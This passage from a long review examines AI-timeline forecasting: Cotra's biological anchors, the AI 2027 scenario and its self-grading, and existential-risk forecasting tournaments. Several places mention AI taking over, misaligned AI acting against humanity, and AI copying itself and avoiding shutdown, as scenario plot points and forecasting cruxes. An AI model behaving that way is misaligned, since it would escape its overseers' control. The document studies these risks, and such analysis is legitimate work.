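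Researchers may since have become more worried. In 2023, 35% of those asked said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved. Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but in Grace's first survey, in 2016, the typical researcher already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance.

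## Quantitative models and written scenarios

Grace's survey respondents gave dates without reasons, so nobody could check where a date came from or what would change it. Some rationalists wanted forecasts that others could examine in detail. They built models in which every assumption is a number that readers can change, and they wrote dated accounts of the coming years that readers can compare with events.

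### The Uncertain Future

In 2009, the Singularity Institute released The Uncertain Future, a web tool whose makers thought futurists relied too heavily on stories. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that the best-known futurists each concentrated on one scenario, although the unknowns allow a great many. They also cited research by Tversky and Kahneman suggesting that even experts become too confident in a scenario they can easily picture.

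The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* describes how the tool divided the arrival of human-level AI into four questions. These were whether such an AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how a nuclear war or another catastrophe might interrupt the research, and how boosting human brains might speed it up. Users answered with probability curves instead of single figures, and could see what experts had said about each point. The software then combined the curves into a probability for each year up to 2070. Many users discovered that they had given the future they thought most likely a probability of less than 50%.

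Some people doubted that a probability for an unprecedented technology means anything. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* replied that people crossing a road look left and right for cars but don't look up for falling anvils. They treat cars as the more probable danger even though nobody has statistics on falling anvils.

They also admitted a serious flaw in the tool, which treated all the answers as independent. Suppose copying a human brain in software needs both very fast computers and very detailed brain scans, and a user gives each a 30% chance of being ready by 2040. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 9%. But both depend on how finely the brain has to be copied. If a rough copy is enough, both will be ready early, and the chance of having both could be as high as 30%. The tool therefore gave too little probability to very early dates and, by the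 same reasoning, to very late ones.

### Biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind appeared in a draft report on AI timelines that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted in September 2020. She warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and that it did not give the foundation's official view. The report was still influential, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander expected the 169-page document to affect millions of dollars in funding.

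Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that computing power was the main obstacle and started from the human brain, the only general intelligence known to exist. A brain has about 10^15 connections between neurons. Each carries roughly one signal a second, and each signal does the work of perhaps one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. That makes 10^15 FLOP a second, though a colleague's review gave a range from a hundredth of that to a hundred times as much. Engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's, so Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computing power as the brain.

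That is the computation needed to run the AI. Training it takes far more, and nobody knew how much more, so Cotra used six guesses, or "anchors". A guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a typical value and a weight for each anchor.

| Anchor | Training is assumed to need | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain does between birth and age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
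| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with weeks to years at a time | 10^37 | |
| Genome | a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
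| Evolution | what all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain doing 10^15 FLOP a second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. This is only slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near transformative, so Cotra raised the anchor. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and by 10^5 FLOP a second for each animal, treating them all as nematode worms. The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest.

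The other half of the model estimates when anyone could afford the computing needed. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

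A simplified calculation might start with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, which would have cost $10^16 in 2020, and assume that both the price of computing and the amount needed halve every two and a half years. By 2025, the cost has fallen by a factor of 16 to about $6 × 10^14, still some 600,000 times a budget of about $1 billion. That gap has to halve a little over 19 times to close. Falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets together halve it 1.3 times a year, so somebody can afford the AI in about 2040.

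Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements, with limits on how far each trend could go, and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. According to Cotra (2022), these figures were close to what she believed at the time after considering other arguments too.

Alexander changed the weights of the anchors, cut the maximum spending by nine-tenths, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and sped up the improvement in algorithms. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. The result seemed robust partly because the changes offset each other. Most made the date later, but the faster algorithms made it earlier. Changing the inputs one at a time would have been a better test.

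### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, written as a dialogue with imaginary opponents. Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten quotes it at length.

Yudkowsky's main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power, worked out when computers would match it, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached that power two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was wrong to reason from the brain's computing power at all. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they use computation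 differently too, so we can't learn anything about AI from how much a brain uses.

He also rejected the idea that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for AI at a steady rate. By his reckoning, Cotra's rate of improvement implied that methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. That would mean researchers could have built any AI system of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power, which he thought absurd. He believed real advances had come from new kinds of method, and he expected the next one to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant.

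Most of the early comments on LessWrong were unfavourable. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, replied that computing power is still the best thing to track, because researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough of it to experiment with. Christiano cited chess data that suggested hardware was the main cause of progress. To win the 1995 computer championship, a modern program would need about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, whereas modern hardware would make the same computing well over 1,000 times cheaper. But he added that no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so the relative importance of hardware depends on which year's performance is the target.

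Yudkowsky's last argument was that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. Armstrong and Sotala had found similar clustering in older predictions. Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, tested the thirty-year pattern on AI Impacts' collection of predictions and found that it fit poorly unless he left out every date after 2100. Yudkowsky thought AI would probably arrive before Cotra's median date, because if the current method was so slow, people would find a better one before the 2050s.

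### Which inputs failed

By early 2026, most forecasters in this circle expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a median of 2050 looked much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander used a report card in which John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra had forecast spending and the price of computing well, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithms, which she had expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, but which became about 200% more efficient. Companies also lengthened their training runs, which she had ignored. As a result, "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had forecast. Over five years, that difference compounds to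 a factor of more than 200.

Correcting this error alone, by assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, moves the date in the calculation above from 2040 to 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of how much less computing was needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research showed that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, like matching the 2012 program, than at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three recent estimates for language models, in which the computing needed halves every six to eight months. These estimates are also uncertain, because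 the companies with the best algorithms often have the most computing power, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Alexander concluded that Cotra's forecasting method had been sound and that one bad input had ruined the result. He gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI before 2050, but said that the new approach to building AI that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. Instead, he said, the existing approach had improved faster than Cotra thought. Yudkowsky's defenders argue that the "reasoning" models of 2024, which improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply, are the sort of change he had in mind.

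Yudkowsky remains unimpressed. He argues that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters should admit that the intuition comes first and the numbers afterwards. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer, and that she would have adjusted something else if a better figure for algorithms had produced an embarrassingly early date. Alexander thought this unlikely because she had used the only suitable study that existed.

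Alexander passed on a more damaging point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's estimate of how far AI lagged behind the brain in efficiency relied partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they could hardly measure the state of algorithms in 2020. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the anchors had little to do with AI.

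The model's great advantage is that people could find its mistake, which they can't do with a survey respondent who simply answers "2050". But the corrected date of 2030 is a new forecast, made with knowledge of what happened up to 2025, and its closeness to current opinion doesn't show that it is right. The original model also understated the uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noted in the early 2020s that it used fixed numbers for the rates of improvement when it should have used ranges. Partly for that reason, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters in this circle now consider likely.

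### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Daniel Kokotajlo admired Cotra's model, and recalls putting his own numbers into her spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. But he became famous for a story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes the next five years in AI year by year. He wrote it at a weekend workshop in 2021 and posted it on LessWrong more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside research had ever talked to an AI.

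He later reviewed it in an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, and someone else evaluated it independently on LessWrong. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) draws on both.

| What Kokotajlo expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, then act as agents | Correct |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs of over $100 million | Correct |
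| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | About right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies control what they say | Correct |
| AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Happened in late 2022 |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Happened in late 2022 |
| AI propaganda surges | Some, but much less than he feared |
| The internet splits into separate ideological versions, such as a Christian one | Did not happen |
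| AI persuasion shifts people's political views | "Probably just wrong about this", he says |

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has an impressive record for a weekend's work. Its correct predictions are specific, and the progression from chatbots to written reasoning to agents was far from obvious at the time. The record is hard to measure, however, because he gave no probabilities from which to calculate a Brier score. People also pay more attention to old forecasts that turned out well. If fifty people had written such scenarios in 2021, the best would look prophetic even if everyone had been guessing, and nobody has collected the others for comparison. A better test is whether Kokotajlo's later forecasts are as accurate.

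### AI 2027 and its grading

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the year after his post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published a much more elaborate scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster. Alexander helped with the writing and publicity.

Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) summarises the scenario's plot. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research enormously, and AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race, cutting corners on safety. The AI could move against humanity as early as 2030 if it has the wrong goals. If its goals are right, a small group of technology executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

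*AI 2027* describes faster AI development than its authors expected. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, and several colleagues had later medians. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. A year can be the most likely one even if the event will probably come later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five would be slower.

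In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 100% means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means that it was half as fast.

The story's predictions varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score in the story rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose to about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly as predicted.

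The team got its headline figure of about 65% by sorting the 15 predictions into categories, averaging within each category, and then averaging the categories. This method gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The direct averages were higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

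For example, suppose seven predictions about computing power run at 90%, and eight others, two in each of four other categories, run at 50%. The average of the 15 predictions is 69%. The average of the five categories is only 58%, because computing power counts for just one-fifth of it.

The team preferred categories because computing power is an input, and they were less sure what abilities a given amount of it would produce. That is a sensible reason, and they can't have chosen the method to make themselves look good, because it made the scenario look less accurate. But the range from 58% to 84% describes the evidence better than any single figure within it.

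To convert 65% into dates, the team divided the story's timeline by 0.65. The story's takeoff spans 2027, from 21 to about 33 months after publication, so the adjusted takeoff runs from 32 to 51 months after publication, or roughly the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

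Later in 2026 the team repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which the story had predicted poorly. They said their worst numerical error was now their prediction of how much the public would care about AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

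The verbal predictions are harder to grade. The team judged most of them to be on pace, but conceded that some were easy or already true when the team published them. The story put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the team estimated the real lead at zero to two months. One reader asked how the team could grade this prediction without naming the leader. The same reader complained that the story didn't define "frequently" when it said companies update their models frequently, and had taken the word to mean every day or week.

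A more fundamental limit is that the scenario describes 2025 as a relatively uneventful year. Its most important claim is that AI will start to improve itself very quickly, and a year of ordinary progress at two-thirds of the predicted speed is only weak evidence about that.

### The model behind the story

AI 2027 based its timing on a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. The model relied heavily on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the model's equations and code. It mainly criticized a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, which the authors had given substantial weight.

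That assumption has large consequences. If the first doubling takes six months and the pace stays constant, ten doublings take five years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first ten take about 39 months, the next ten take only 14 more, and the horizon becomes infinite after exactly five years. So the equation guarantees an explosion regardless of the data on AI, for the same reason as the theoretical models Ord studied. Titotal argued that neither the data nor the authors' reasons justified such a curve.

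The authors had also circulated a graph that did not match their model, and the mistake affects the grading. By February 2026, METR's measure for tasks completed with 80% reliability was advancing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that fitted the story, but at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph.

The team has since accepted much of the general point. It now says that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer, and that different assumptions about the curve lead to very different dates. In 2026 it gave most weight to "coding uplift", which measures how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers at an uplift of about 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes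 about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

This is much easier to follow, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured well. A reader of the February grading complained that only one study had timed programmers at work and that all the other evidence was people's own impressions. The reader cited reports from Anthropic's staff of speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the lower figure gives a wait of 30 months and the higher figure gives seven months.

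The team found it reassuring that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accepted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

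A story with many steps is less probable than any one of them, but detail makes it more convincing. Its probability is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* breaks the question up this way, starting with the chance of human-level AI within a century.

In *AI 2027*, AI greatly speeds up its own development, the American government draws the companies closer, China steals the leading model, both countries cut corners, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.8^5, or 33%. Five more details at 80% each would lower it to 11%, although most readers would probably find the longer version more believable.

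This is a reason to doubt the story, but a much weaker reason to doubt its conclusion, because AI could escape human control without China stealing anything. If the five-step path has a 33% chance and a quarter of all other futures end the same way, the total chance of that outcome is about 50%. Critics leave out those other routes when they multiply the probabilities of a long list of steps and announce a tiny risk. Enthusiasts who find the one route persuasive overlook how many things it requires.

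The authors reply that they wrote the scenario so that it could be checked, and Alexander hoped that it would at least get people to say exactly where they disagreed. They describe one path in detail, later check whether events are roughly following it, and then adjust the predicted pace. That is a good use for a scenario, and the published grades show that they meant it. It doesn't solve the problem that Rayhawk and colleagues identified in 2009. A reader who remembers only the title will remember a year that the lead author already thought was somewhat too early.

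### Technology and politics

Nardo finds that in both of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the technical forecasts held up fairly well but most of the political and cultural ones did not. In *AI 2027*, for example, China brings its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing with one another in December 2026. Nardo thinks this is because anyone willing to extend a straight line on a graph, however strange the result sounded, could foresee a good deal about AI's abilities, while there is no such line for how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

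Two scenarios with the same lead author are a small sample, and technical forecasts can also fail badly, as Cotra's figure for algorithms did. But most of the technical errors concerned speed, so a forecaster can correct them by moving the predicted dates earlier or later. Changing the dates would not have corrected the predictions of a divided internet and a centralised Chinese project, which were wrong about what would happen.

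Nardo expects politics to matter more in future, which would make the community's record a weaker guide than it looks. The AI Futures Project has responded by narrowing its claims. Since 2026 it has forecast how AI will develop if progress is as fast as is technically feasible, leaving out possible government intervention. If governments do slow AI down, developments that come later than forecast will no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

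## Scored forecasts: tournaments and track records

Rationalists have also made forecasts that anyone can score since LessWrong's early years. At first, most of these forecasters scored only their own predictions. Later, tournaments brought in forecasters who had no ties to the community and no particular view of AI.

### Keeping one's own score

PredictionBook, a website from the company that built LessWrong, was an early tool for scoring forecasts. Users entered a prediction with a probability and a deadline, then marked it right or wrong after the deadline. The site plotted each user's calibration. Measuring calibration requires many predictions that resolve soon.

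Alexander did much the same in public. From 2014 he began most years with a list of predictions, each with a probability between 50% and 99%, and a year later he published a table of how many had come true at each level. His results were usually close to the stated probabilities, but one year's table is a weak test. If a perfectly calibrated person makes twenty predictions at 90%, about eighteen should come true, but sixteen or fewer will come true about 13% of the time by chance. The 50% row doesn't measure calibration, because each prediction could equally have been worded as its opposite, which would turn a success into a failure. Many of the predictions also concerned Alexander's own life and blog, which he knew better than anyone and could partly control.

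Tetlock's Good Judgment Project provided stronger evidence that forecasting is a skill. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, with thousands of volunteers forecasting world events. The project called its best performers "superforecasters", and they tended to stay ahead in later years, which luck wouldn't explain. Some LessWrong users took part, and many rationalists saw the results as support for habits they already recommended, such as starting from base rates and revising in small steps.

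Tetlock then turned to existential risk, the community's own subject. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal hosted by Bostrom's institute at Oxford, called for a new kind of tournament that would still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy, but would also be used to find ways to settle long-term debates in which neither side can prove the other wrong. This was a big step, because the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years.

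### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The new tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its organisers, who included Tetlock, work at the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general.

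Williams, who helped write up the results on biological risk, cautions that these experts don't represent their fields, because the organisers looked for some of them at groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore compared skilled generalists with a group that overlapped heavily with the movement most worried about AI.

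*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the tournament, whose forecasts it uses to weigh the dangers of faster research. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, and later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Participants could revise their forecasts as the discussion went on. Each team also wrote a shared page with its best argument for its median forecast and the best arguments for higher and lower ones.

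There were 59 questions, many of them about several dates. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left.

The organisers couldn't reward correct predictions of extinction after the event, so they rewarded other things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists accurate forecasts of nearer events, arguments that persuaded other participants, and correct guesses about other participants' forecasts. Rewarding such guesses is called reciprocal scoring. It gives people a reason to think hard about a question that won't be resolved in their lifetime, on the theory that careful thinkers will reach similar answers. But it can also reward someone for correctly guessing what a group believes when the group is wrong.

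The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. Most come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The nuclear figures come from a comment on the announcement, in which a reader quoted them.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
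| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The organisers point out that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points. But the relative gaps were similar, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. So part of the disagreement seems to have been about how likely the world is to end from any cause, not just AI.

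The groups were closer on questions with plenty of historical data. Several teams used the frequency of past diseases that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years to estimate a 20–24% chance of another by 2100. Forecasters in both groups mostly gave lower figures because medicine has improved. They had no comparable historical record to start from when forecasting AI.

### Why nobody budged

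Four months of argument changed few minds, despite the prizes for persuasion. The gap between the groups was large, but Bayesian updating could have closed it. To move from the superforecasters' 0.38% (odds of about 1 to 262) to the experts' 3% (about 1 to 32), a superforecaster would have needed evidence eight times as likely in a world where AI kills everyone as in one where it doesn't. Three independent pieces of evidence that each favoured extinction by two to one would have been enough. Either the experts had no such evidence, or they couldn't persuade the superforecasters that they did.

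Some of the reasons were practical. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies and knowing their teammates only by anonymous usernames. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question. Another commenter said that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. If the AI specialists left at the same rate as the other experts, only about sixteen of them stayed to the end.

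Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote an account of the tournament that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He thought the organisers should have concentrated on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability, instead of spreading the discussion over dozens of questions.

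Yet hype can't explain the whole gap. When the organisers later told superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only to 1%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less flattering reason. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, and do it more freely when no result will arrive in time to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding is weak support, because anyone who sincerely expects trouble only after AI surpasses humans would show the same pattern. The second is harder to excuse, because these participants could have asked the others how worried they were.

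Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and both groups' estimates were far lower. He thinks people who reject expert opinion on vaccines should defer to it, so consistency seemed to require him to defer too. But McCluskey's account made the superforecasters' arguments sound like ones he had dismissed long ago. He moved to between 20% and 25%, the lowest estimate he could honestly give. He also observed that the outcome will do little to settle the dispute between the two groups. If humanity still exists in 2100, that will favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by only about 1.03 to 1.

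### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Four of the questions were about AI's abilities. Three of these were about performance on tests: MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had also bet on. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, and a Brier score that treats each result as a yes-or-no event.

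| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier | Experts' Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" every time. On the Olympiad, the experts did about as well as Christiano and worse than Yudkowsky.

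The two groups' Brier scores on that question are similar, at (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts. But the experts had given the gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so by Bayes' rule the result shifts the odds towards the experts by that factor. The logarithmic score shows this difference better, at −5.4 for the superforecasters and −3.5 for the experts.

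Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That is far too high, because the results share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, and so are closer to one surprise than to four.

The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups overestimated how fast green technology would advance, the experts by more. The experts predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In these cases the experts expected more of new technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

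Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions were about. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

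The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run risk forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and those forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate quarter. This removes a popular reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it doesn't support the experts' 3% either. The earlier report had found that people who were good at predicting other participants' views, which is what reciprocal scoring measures, gave lower risks. That now looks like weaker evidence than it did in 2023, because reciprocal scoring is meant to stand in for accuracy about the world, and accuracy showed no such pattern.

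Forecasters with strong records disagree about the risk from AI, and some have given much higher numbers than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on the summary of the tournament's results noted that thirteen members of Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with excellent records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity. AI could take control without killing that many people, but this difference is unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold gap. Samotsvety and the combined forecast on Metaculus also did well more than once in the yearly contest that grew out of Alexander's predictions, and both gave higher risks from AI than the typical superforecaster.

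The next large group of questions settles in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were worried about AI. All were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in effective altruism. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

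The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The other side's median fell from 25% to 20%, though several of those who lowered their figures cited something outside the project, the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed, and neither was laziness.

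The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change somebody's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good crux. A worried person puts the risk at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate of the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, must still be 25%, so the person can't expect in advance to become less worried, but can know which outcome would lower the estimate.

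The best crux that both sides shared was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For one typical pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain whatever happened by 2030. Economic growth and most measures of AI's abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were even weaker cruxes.

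The two sides agreed on more than one would guess from their headline numbers. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, and the worried side gave 88%. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried side 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

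The dates reflected the old dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried side started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Neither side treated its starting point as a forecast that the other could disprove, and it's hard to see what result by 2030 could disprove either one. But the sceptics did say that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, which theory had not done.

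### Three years of news

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show whether events resolve disagreements that argument did not. It began in the summer of 2025 and surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Tetlock and Karger found that most of its early forecasts fell far short of the predictions made by heads of AI companies. They also found that half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

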